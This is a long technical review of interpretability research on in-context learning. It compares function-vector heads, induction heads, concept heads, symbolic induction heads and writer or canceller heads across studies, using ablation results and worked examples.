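Removing the state space head in Hymba's first layer reduced performance on knowledge tasks more than removing any other single head. This head may do something basic that the model needs for any task. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) found a similar dependence on the first layer in newer hybrids, whose non-attention layers also keep a fixed-size state. The prompts listed eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for one of the values. Removing the first layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, accuracy stayed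 at 100% when the first three layers were replaced with a linear function applied to each token separately, so those layers didn't need to combine information from different tokens for this task.

Zeng and colleagues also showed that in hybrids, the non-attention layers just before an attention layer can determine which value it retrieves. When the researchers copied those layers' output at the last token from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, Qwen3.5-9B answered the first prompt's question 99% of the time. Removing the same layers left accuracy at 100% because later attention layers retrieved the answer instead, so an ablation alone would not have revealed the removed layers' role. The non-attention layers in Hymba and Zamba2 might likewise help FV heads identify the task from the examples, even though the top FV heads are mainly attention heads.

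On the reading tasks, adding the FV heads' outputs had smaller and less consistent effects, and Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that function vectors are not key to this kind of task. The Zamba2 and Mamba2 results are weak evidence for this, since examples raised their scores by less than one point, leaving almost no gain for any head to explain. Qwen2.5 provides better evidence because it gained 14.8 points from examples, but adding the FV heads' outputs made it perform worse. In both transformers, none of the top 2% of heads for reading tasks were also in the top 2% for knowledge tasks.

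In the reading tasks, the model can copy its answer from the labels in the examples, as it can in the classification tasks where Crosbie and Shutova found that induction heads matter. Induction heads might therefore explain some of the performance on the reading tasks that function vectors don't, but Wang, Tse and Zhu did not test induction heads in any of the six models.

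## Heads that fit neither type neatly

In the transformers that Wang, Tse and Zhu tested, function vectors explained little of what examples contribute to reading tasks such as judging sentiment. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) examined such tasks in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, and their results favour induction heads more than the twelve-model comparison does. They also divide what examples contribute into two parts, and neither of the usual head types corresponds exactly to one part.

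### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

The first part is task recognition, working out from the examples what the possible answers are, such as "positive" and "negative". The second is task learning, working out which inputs go with which label. A model that can only do task recognition will guess between the two labels, and a model that fails at task recognition may answer with an unrelated word.

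To find heads for each part, the researchers used the fact that a model has an output vector for every token. It scores a token by how well the final residual stream matches that token's vector. The output vectors of a task's labels span a small subspace, which is a plane if there are two labels. For each head, they computed

recognition score = ‖p‖

learning score = average over wrong labels y′ of { a · (u(y) − u(y′)) } / ‖p‖

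Here a is the head's output at the last position, p is the part of a that lies in the label subspace, and u(y) is the output vector of the correct label y. In this invented example, the two labels have output vectors of length 1 at right angles, and the correct answer is "positive":

| Head | Push towards "positive" | Push towards "negative" | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
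| A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Head A makes both labels much more likely than other words but barely favours one label over the other. Head B has a smaller output, but nearly all of it favours the right label. The recognition score is a length, so it ignores direction, and a head that made both labels less likely would score as high as Head A if it acted equally strongly. The score therefore needs to be checked with an ablation.

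Yang, Cho and Inoue tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven classification datasets, with eight examples per prompt. In Llama 3 8B, nearly all of the intact model's answers were valid labels. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut that share to about 20%. Accuracy can't exceed the share of valid labels, so it was far below the 40% expected from guessing among the labels. Removing the top learning heads instead lowered accuracy by about 30%, but the share of valid labels by only about 10%.

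Another experiment scrambled the letters in the example texts, which left the labels readable but gave the model no usable link between text and label. Removing learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing recognition heads still greatly reduced performance. This is good evidence that the two groups of heads do different things.

### Where induction heads come in

Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads, and the two groups overlapped far more than expected by chance. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, in about the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning, as randomly chosen heads would. The researchers conclude that induction heads help mainly by identifying the labels, which would explain why removing them harms classification so much.

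The explanation doesn't fit all of the earlier evidence. When Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads, accuracy on their letter tasks fell to about chance level (50%). If the model had lost track of the labels, its accuracy should have fallen below chance, unless the scoring compared only the two labels with each other.

Another result from Yang, Cho and Inoue supports the same conclusion. When they replaced labels such as "negative" and "positive" with digits, removing the recognition heads had little effect. A head that copies labels from the prompt should copy "0" as readily as "negative", so these heads seem to depend partly on what the original labels mean. Crosbie and Shutova found the opposite for induction heads, which mattered most when the labels were meaningless. The recognition heads also sit significantly deeper in the model than the induction heads, so the two groups can't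 be the same, although they overlap.

### How far this conflicts with the twelve-model result

The conflict is smaller than it looks, mostly because Yang, Cho and Inoue define "induction head" differently. They ranked heads by how much attention each one gives, from the last colon of a few-shot prompt, to the labels in the examples, rather than by the usual test on repeated random tokens. FV heads also attend to those labels. Seven of the top ten FV heads that Todd and colleagues found in GPT-J scored low on the usual test, but they would probably score high on this one. Removing the top "induction heads" by this measure may therefore remove many FV heads.

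The recognition heads also behave like FV heads when their outputs are added to a prompt. When the researchers summed these heads' average outputs and added the result to prompts without examples, accuracy rose to about its few-shot level. Vectors from the learning heads worked less well, except in the two Qwen models, where they did equally well. Yet the recognition heads are probably not just FV heads, because signalling the type of answer adds little to a head's FV score. And when the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment, the vectors from the learning heads worked better.

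The tasks also differ, since the answer in all seven datasets is one of a few fixed labels, whereas most of Yin and Steinhardt's test tasks are abstractive. Yang, Cho and Inoue describe Yin and Steinhardt's study as finding a strong overlap between induction and FV heads, although it found little or none. In their own experiments, they did not exclude the top FV heads from ablation.

One of their experiments went beyond fixed labels, using prompts that combined two tasks, as in "France, big → Paris, small". They identified recognition heads for the capitals and for the opposites separately. Removing the recognition heads for either task clearly hurt the other, although the two tasks share no answers. Removing the same number of learning heads had little effect, so the number of missing heads doesn't explain the damage. Some recognition heads therefore seem useful for few-shot prompts in general.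 It would help to know how these heads score on random tokens and on the FV test.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Yang, Cho and Inoue use a broad definition of induction heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the familiar token induction heads, which copy text one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name by its meaning.

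The word "waxwing", for example, might consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When a model is about to repeat the word, a token head attends to "w" and raises the probability that the model outputs it next. A concept head attends to "wing", because models tend to gather the meaning of a word at its last token.

The researchers scored both kinds by their effects. They gave the model a random sequence followed by a word, then repeated the sequence up to the point where the word should start. They saved each head's output at that point and inserted it into a run where the first half of the text was different, so that there was nothing to copy. Like the FV score, the result is an average gain in probability:

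- The token copying score is the gain for the very next token, with random tokens in place of the word.
- The concept copying score is the gain for the word's second token, one step later.

In the example, the concept score measures how much the head's output just before "w" raises the probability that "ax" follows "w". A head that copies only the next token should not have this effect. These increases are small. The top concept head in Llama 2 7B scored about 0.001, but that was about ten times the next-highest score.

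Few heads ranked near the top on both scores. Concept heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers.

### Removing each kind

The main ablation used numbered lists. A prompt gave ten French words, for instance, then the English translations of the first nine, and the model had to supply the tenth. Other lists asked for synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies. Feucht and colleagues used 1,024 prompts per task and mean ablation. These were the results in Llama 2 7B:

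| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalising words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Large drop |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it has two ways to copy them. With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence instead of repeating it exactly. Llama 3 8B replaced a short Python loop with an equivalent single line.

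Feucht and colleagues chose token heads by how much they promote the right token, and removing these heads from Llama 2 7B barely harmed translation. This agrees with the twelve-model comparison on translation and answers the objection that heads chosen by attention alone may not copy.

However, the standard induction score is measured on random tokens, which don't form words, so it probably misses many concept heads. If induction includes copying by meaning, some induction heads matter a great deal for translation.

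The separation was less clear in other models. In Llama 3 8B, capitalising words seemed to draw on both kinds of head, and in OLMo 2 7B, removing concept heads also hurt the copying of random tokens. The biggest exception was Pythia 6.9B, where removing token heads also hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers have no good explanation, but they suggest that the two kinds of head may still be partly fused in Pythia, since it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other three models on at least 2 trillion.

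That exception matters because most of the models in the 2025 comparison are Pythia models. Unlike Yin and Steinhardt, however, Feucht and colleagues did not exclude FV heads from ablation, so the damage could come from heads that belong to both types.

### The word and the task

Concept heads and FV heads are related. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest FV score, by a large margin. Across all heads, the two scores correlate positively but weakly in each of the four models.

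To see whether the two kinds do the same thing, Feucht and colleagues copied head outputs between translation prompts with five examples each:

| Heads | Copied from | Inserted into | Llama 2 7B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept heads | Spanish to Italian, with the word for "child" | Japanese to Chinese, with another word | "Child" in Chinese |
| FV heads | French to English | German to Russian | The German word's meaning, in English |

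The concept heads determined which word the model translated, and the FV heads determined the output language. However, FV heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt did not make the model switch from Chinese to Italian.

A model needs both pieces of information to translate, so removing either kind of head lowers accuracy. The capitals task may work the same way. Concept heads could bring "Egypt" to the final colon while FV heads bring the instruction to name a capital, although this study didn't test that. If so, a drop in few-shot accuracy doesn't show that the removed heads represented the task, because they may have carried the query instead. This doubt partly applies to the FV ablations in the twelve models, since at least one strong head in Llama 2 7B seems to do both.

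### Induction over rules

Some tasks have a pattern but no fixed pairing of inputs and answers. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B triples of arbitrary tokens that followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. A prompt had two complete triples and one to finish, as in this simplified version:

> lamp fox lamp, seven blue seven, tree coin

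The answer is "tree", and the model was right 95% of the time. Literal induction doesn't help, because "coin" has not occurred before. The answer is in the prompt, but the model has to infer the rule to know which word to repeat. The researchers describe a circuit with three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the first two. They write down its role, A or B, and not the word itself.
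2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to those third words and predict the role that comes next, here A.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished triple, "tree", and promote it.

The heads in the first two stages were found by pairing prompts such as "lamp fox lamp", which follows the rule ABA, and "fox lamp lamp", which follows ABB. Both end in "lamp", but it has the role A in the first and B in the second. If copying a head's output from one prompt into the other shifts the answer towards the rule of the prompt it came from, the head must carry the role.

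Like FV heads, symbolic induction heads attend from the final position to the answers in the examples, and their output depends more on the rule than on the words. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between the two kinds of head from the earlier study. But a few strong heads can produce a high correlation when most heads score near zero on both measures. Yang, Campbell and colleagues also found that symbolic induction heads are distinct from standard induction heads.

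### Replacing symbolic induction with a vector

A correlation can't show that function vectors do what symbolic induction heads do. Wessel tested this by intervening in Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads. She built a vector for each rule from prompts with ten examples and added it to prompts that contained only the unfinished triple. She then removed the seven symbolic induction heads or the nine retrieval heads at the final position. The table shows accuracy on 200 prompts per rule:

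| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Vector added | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads removed | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13.0% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% | 0.5% |

If the vector fully replaced the output of the symbolic induction heads, removing those heads should not reduce accuracy. Removing them did no harm on ABB, but accuracy on ABA fell by 21 points, far more than sampling error would produce, so the vector replaced only part of their output. The leading symbolic induction heads come after the point where Wessel added the vector, so perhaps they normally strengthen its effect on ABA. The retrieval heads were necessary for both rules. This fits the view that a function vector specifies the task and later parts of the model work out the answer.

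The test has two weaknesses as evidence about FV heads. First, the vector came from 29 heads chosen for their effect on this task, not for their FV scores. Those 29 include the symbolic induction heads, so it is not very surprising that a vector containing their average output can stand in for them. Second, the vector had to be scaled up to 25 times its natural size. Accuracy on ABA was 2% at natural size and 55% at ten times natural size.

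Another of her experiments supports the resemblance more directly. She copied the outputs of symbolic induction heads from a prompt with ten examples into one with none. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on ABA rose from 2.5% to 35.5% when the unfinished triple was the same in both prompts, and to 38.5% when the prompts had no words in common. The heads' output therefore hardly depended on the words, as one would expect of a function vector. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose from 1% to 31% with the same triple and to 23% with no words in common, so the output there depended partly on the words.

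Models can also learn these rules without symbolic induction heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small on ABA and ABB sequences alone. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. They appear to keep the two query words in separate parts of the residual stream, and the rule determines which word moves to the part that the model reads its answer from. The evidence for this last step comes from the geometry of the activations, not from ablations.

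Whether the models represented the rule abstractly depended on how varied the training data was. Li and Webb computed each rule's average activation at the example's third word and swapped one for the other. This changed almost none of the answers in a model trained on 200 examples, and all of them in a model trained on 100,000. Networks without attention heads showed the same signs of abstraction. But these models had only one kind of task to learn, so heads that work across tasks were less useful to them than to a language model.

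### Learning to add one

The function induction heads in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* are wired like induction heads, but they write "+1" instead of copying a token, which seems like something an FV head would do.

The researchers studied these heads mainly in Gemma 2 9B, where they make up six of the model's 672. Given 16 examples of sums such as "1+1=3", the model applied the off-by-one rule correctly to 86% of new sums. When the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs with those the same heads produce on ordinary addition, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Zero and mean ablation of the six heads gave the same result. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

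Removing the same six heads also lowered accuracy on other tasks that involve a shift, such as a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet, so the heads are not specific to addition. They also pass a test much like the one for function vectors. The researchers took the outputs of these heads and three weaker ones from off-by-one prompts and added them to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", which made the model favour "4".

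In Llama 2 7B, the researchers found no overlap between their function induction heads, in layers 29–31, and the ten strongest FV heads that Todd and colleagues had identified, in layers 9–16. They suggest that function induction heads are nonetheless a special case of FV heads, which the model uses when a task has a second step that it carries out in its late layers.

The comparison is weak evidence that the two types are separate. Llama 2 7B gets only 6% of off-by-one sums right, and the combined output of its function induction heads is closer to "+2". The FV ranking also comes from tasks such as naming capitals and antonyms, which have no second step, so a head that adds one to a finished sum had little chance of scoring well. Computing FV scores on off-by-one addition in Gemma 2 9B would be a fairer test of whether the six heads belong among the FV heads.

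## What the function vector score selects

Which heads count as FV heads depends on the tasks, the prompt format, the baseline and how researchers measure a head's effect. Several studies have varied these choices and found different heads, which matters for the claim that FV heads drive few-shot learning.

### Writers and cancellers

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang asked whether the heads that respond to a prompt's examples all push towards the right answer. The study covers Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has four examples and a query:

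> 3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

The label is "A" if the two numbers add up to more than 7, so the answer is "A". The prompt never includes the rule. Under the other three rules in this family, the label depends on whether the first number is above 3, whether the second is, or whether the two are equal. In a second family, it depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Two families and three models make six settings. In each one, Wang selected heads in two steps:

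1. Wang measured how strongly each head's output directly favoured the right label over the wrong one. Subtracting the same figure for prompts with shuffled labels left the part that depends on the examples. The shortlist included every head for which this part was statistically significant, plus the 20 to 27 heads with the largest total effect in either direction.
2. Wang then made pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules behind the examples, and carried one head's direct contribution over from the first prompt to the second. A head's effect is the share of the gap between the two prompts that this closes:

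effect = average over pairs of (R_transfer − R₂) / (R₁ − R₂)

Here R is the margin, log P(right label) − log P(wrong label), where the right label is the one given by the first prompt's rule. Suppose the margin is 0.8 on the first prompt and −0.4 on the second, and one head's contribution raises the second margin to −0.1. The effect is the increase of 0.3 divided by the original gap of 1.2, or 0.25. Wang called heads with a significant effect of at least 0.05 "writers" and those at −0.05 or below "cancellers". The six settings produced 54 writers and 27 cancellers, with some heads counted once for each family.

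Wang then zero-ablated each group on 500 new prompts per setting. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points:

| Model | Rules | Intact | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Comparison | 54.6% | 49.4% | 61.4% | 57.6% |
| Pythia 1B | Comparison | 57.6% | 41.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | Comparison | 60.8% | 53.6% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
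| Pythia 410M | Divisibility | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Pythia 1B | Divisibility | 54.6% | 31.2% | 58.2% | 38.6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | Divisibility | 56.2% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 50.4% |

Wang took the strongest canceller in each setting, kept its attention weights and shuffled the content it read from different positions. This removed 52–83% of the head's direct push against the right label, so most of that push depends on what the head reads and where, rather than being a fixed bias. One possible explanation is "copy suppression", which Wang cites from earlier work, in which heads suppress tokens that earlier parts of the model predict too strongly. In 23 of the 27 cases, an earlier layer contained a writer that the canceller could be correcting, but Wang didn't test whether it does.

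*Function Induction and Task Generalization* also describes pairs of heads in Gemma 2 9B that have opposing effects. The researchers suspect that grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, helps such pairs develop. Pythia doesn't use grouped-query attention, so its cancellers must have another cause.

### What a total near zero can hide

Pythia 410M on the comparison rules shows why the sign of a head's effect matters. These are the average changes in the margin:

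| Replacement for the heads' output | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Average over the task | −0.34 | +0.29 | −0.17 |

With zero ablation, removing the eight writers multiplies the odds of the right label by about 0.78, and removing the six cancellers multiplies them by about 1.33. Removing all 14 leaves the odds unchanged, so an experimenter who tried only that would conclude that the heads hardly matter.

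The same could happen in any study that removes a group of heads and reports only the total effect. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads from their larger models, accuracy fell only slightly more than when they removed random heads. The individual heads may contribute little, or some may help while others hurt, a difference the induction score doesn't measure. Removing the heads with positive effects separately from those with negative effects would show which explanation is correct.

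The near-perfect cancellation also depends on the ablation method. Mean ablation of both groups lowered the margin by 0.17, clearly different from zero. Accuracy and the average margin can also move in opposite directions. When Wang zeroed both groups in Pythia 410M on the divisibility rules, the average margin fell by 0.14 but accuracy rose by 8.4 points. This can happen if the margin falls a lot on a few prompts and rises slightly on many others, enough to change the answer.

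### How much the accuracy gains show

Part of the accuracy gain from removing heads may come from the models giving the more common label more often. If all number pairs and rules are equally likely, a model that always gave the label for "no" would get about 61% of the comparison prompts and 71% of the divisibility prompts right, and no intact model did better than that.

For divisibility, mean ablation of the writers raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points in all three models, even though ablation should make the models worse. When Wang zeroed the writers in Pythia 1B instead, accuracy fell to 31.2%, close to the 29% a model would get by always choosing the rarer label.

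Four examples may also fit more than one rule. The labels in the prompt above match the rule "is the second number above 3?", which gives "B" for the query. A head that followed this rule would seem to oppose the right answer, although its output would be reasonable given the examples.

The evidence that the two groups have opposite effects is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Wang assigned the roles using pairs of prompts with the same query, and a head that always favours the same label by the same amount has no effect in that test. Mean ablation leaves such a constant preference in place, and mean-ablating the cancellers still raised the average margin in all six settings. Accuracy changed less consistently, by −0.2 to +7.4 points.

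### Roles that change with the task

Wang also removed the same groups from Pythia 410M on four-example prompts for antonyms and capitals. On antonyms, removing the cancellers from the comparison rules lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so those heads supported the correct answer there. On capitals, removing either family's cancellers raised the correct answer's logit, by 0.14 and 0.23. Whether a head is a "writer" or a "canceller" therefore depends on the task.

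Since the FV score is an average over tasks, it can hide differences between them. A head that raises the right answer's probability by 0.06 on antonyms and lowers it by 0.04 on capitals would score 0.01 over the two tasks.

Ranking heads by the size of their effect is no more reliable. Wang ranked all heads by how much removing them changed the margin, in either direction, and compared the top 20 in each setting with the writers and cancellers. On the comparison rules, the top 20 included nine of the 14 cancellers but only one of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, they included one of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers. The same caution applies to Bansal and colleagues' ranking of the heads in OPT-66B.

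Wang's results don't directly apply to the twelve-model comparison. The shortlist includes heads with effects in either direction, but heads that oppose the right answer get negative FV scores, so many of the cancellers might not count as FV heads. Wang didn't compute standard FV scores. Both possible labels also usually appear in the prompt in Wang's tasks, while most of Yin and Steinhardt's test tasks are abstractive.

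### Changing the prompt's format

A function vector for antonyms might represent the idea of an antonym, or something narrower, such as how to answer antonym questions in one format. Gustaw Opiełka, Hannes Rosenbusch and Claire Stevenson tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. For each of seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, they wrote 50 prompts in each of three formats: English word pairs, word pairs involving another language, and English multiple-choice questions. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

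The researchers selected FV heads by their average effect over all three formats and summed the heads' outputs to form vectors. For the same concept, the vectors from word pairs and from multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so they grouped by format and not by concept. The grouping remained when the model had to answer the multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers alone don't explain it.

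Even so, some of the same heads mattered in different formats. The researchers took heads' average outputs from one format and inserted them into prompts in another format whose examples made no sense. In each test on Llama 3.1 70B, the top five heads included one to four of the usual top five FV heads. Going from multiple choice to English word pairs, the best head raised the right answer's probability by 0.23, so nearly orthogonal vectors can still share something useful. In the opposite direction, the largest increase was only 0.02.

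Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found much less dependence on format when only the wording changed. He made vectors for 12 tasks in six models by subtracting the average residual stream without examples from the average with examples. Each task had eight wordings, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =". In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the capitals vectors reached 66.5% accuracy on the wording they came from and 63.2% on the others. The largest drop was in Spanish translation, from 83.3% to 65.6%. The similarity between two vectors barely predicted whether one would work in place of the other.

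These vectors come from the whole residual stream, not from selected heads, and the accuracies are for the best layer and strength. But the main difference from the previous study is probably that all eight wordings ask for the answer itself, whereas a multiple-choice question also requires the model to compare the options and give the right letter. Function vectors seem to work across different wordings of an open question, as Todd and colleagues also found, but not reliably across different kinds of question.

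### Heads that carry the concept

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose output depends on the concept and not on the format. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then measured how well these similarities matched a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every pair that shares a concept. This method is called representational similarity analysis. Here is an invented example with four prompts:

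| Pair of prompts | Same concept? | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms as word pairs, antonyms as multiple choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Plurals as word pairs, plurals as multiple choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Antonyms as word pairs, plurals as word pairs | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonyms as multiple choice, plurals as multiple choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Antonyms as word pairs, plurals as multiple choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
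| Plurals as word pairs, antonyms as multiple choice | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rank correlation with the column of ones and zeros is 0.83 for Head X and zero for Head Y, whose output depends on the format. Summing the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations gives a "concept vector". These heads differ from the concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found, which copy the meaning of a particular word.

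The concept vector heads are in similar layers to the FV heads but are mostly different heads. The two top-five lists share no heads in any of the four models, and the top-20 lists share between zero and four. Longer lists overlap more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-100 lists share 28 heads, while two random lists would share about ten.

To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers used prompts with three antonym pairs, two English–French translations and a new word. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B put a probability of 49% on the start of the French translation and 2% on "sweet". The table shows which token gained most when they added an antonym vector:

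| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | Start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The multiple-choice prompts put their answers in brackets, so the function vector had encoded the layout as well as the task. The concept vector gave the same answer each time.

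Concept vectors had very little effect on prompts without examples, whereas function vectors can make a model perform a task even on such prompts. A concept vector seems to strengthen a task that the prompt already contains. Inserting the output of a single concept vector head into the nonsensical prompts also didn't restore the right answer, which is why these heads have low FV scores.

This supports the view that FV heads do more to produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the concept vector heads are unnecessary. They might pass information to the FV heads or act as a backup, and the researchers leave both possibilities open. Testing whether they act as a backup would require removing both kinds of head together.

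### Instructions instead of examples

A prompt can also describe the task, as in "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the FV score to such instructions. They averaged each head's output over instructed prompts, then measured how much that average helped when they replaced the instruction with uninformative text, such as an unrelated passage or an instruction for another task.

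The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had seven heads in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average. A few heads therefore seem to serve both kinds of prompt, but most heads on the usual FV list are there because the researchers used examples.

The example heads are more specialised than the instruction heads. Davidson and colleagues built vectors from each group of heads using their outputs on the other kind of prompt. In most tests, the instruction heads' outputs on examples worked better than the example heads' outputs on instructions. The instruction heads also had lower scores, which suggests that the model spreads task information from instructions over more heads. The standard score therefore finds the heads relevant to few-shot learning, but not a general store of tasks.

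### Choosing heads by how unusual their output is

Adler and colleagues kept the examples but ranked the heads by the size of their deviation, which is a head's average output on a task minus the output expected from its behaviour on ordinary text. The FV score requires a separate run for every head on every shuffled prompt, or 448 runs per prompt in GPT-J. Once the researchers have the expected outputs, the deviation requires only one run per prompt.

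The two methods select mostly different heads in Gemma 2 2B, partly because they tend to select from different layers. The heads with the highest FV scores are mostly in layers 12–15, and the same head ranks first on all six tasks. The heads with the largest deviations are mostly in layers 6–9 and vary more between tasks.

The researchers also built the vectors in two ways, by summing either the heads' average outputs or their deviations. These are the accuracies on prompts without examples:

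| Task | FV-score heads, outputs | FV-score heads, deviations | Deviation heads, outputs | Deviation heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capitals | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tenses | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Languages of countries | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Currencies of countries | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

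Much of the difference on past tenses came from how the researchers built the vector, not from which heads they chose. Building it from the FV-score heads' deviations instead of their outputs raised the result from 47% to 87%. The choice of heads mattered more for capitals and currencies, where only the FV-score heads worked, and for French translation, where the deviation heads did better.

The FV-score heads did much better on antonyms than on translation, although the right answer's average probability on shuffled prompts was 0.35 for antonyms and 0.04 for translation. This may seem surprising, because restoring a head adds little when the model can already guess the answer from a shuffled prompt. The deviation method has a different weakness, because the size of a deviation doesn't show whether the head supports or opposes the right answer.

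In GPT-J, the two selections worked equally well and shared four to seven of their ten heads, depending on the task. The low overlap in Gemma 2 2B may therefore be specific to that model.

The lists overlap so little in Gemma 2 2B that an experimenter could remove the heads on one list while keeping those on the other, then compare how much few-shot accuracy drops to find out which heads the model needs.
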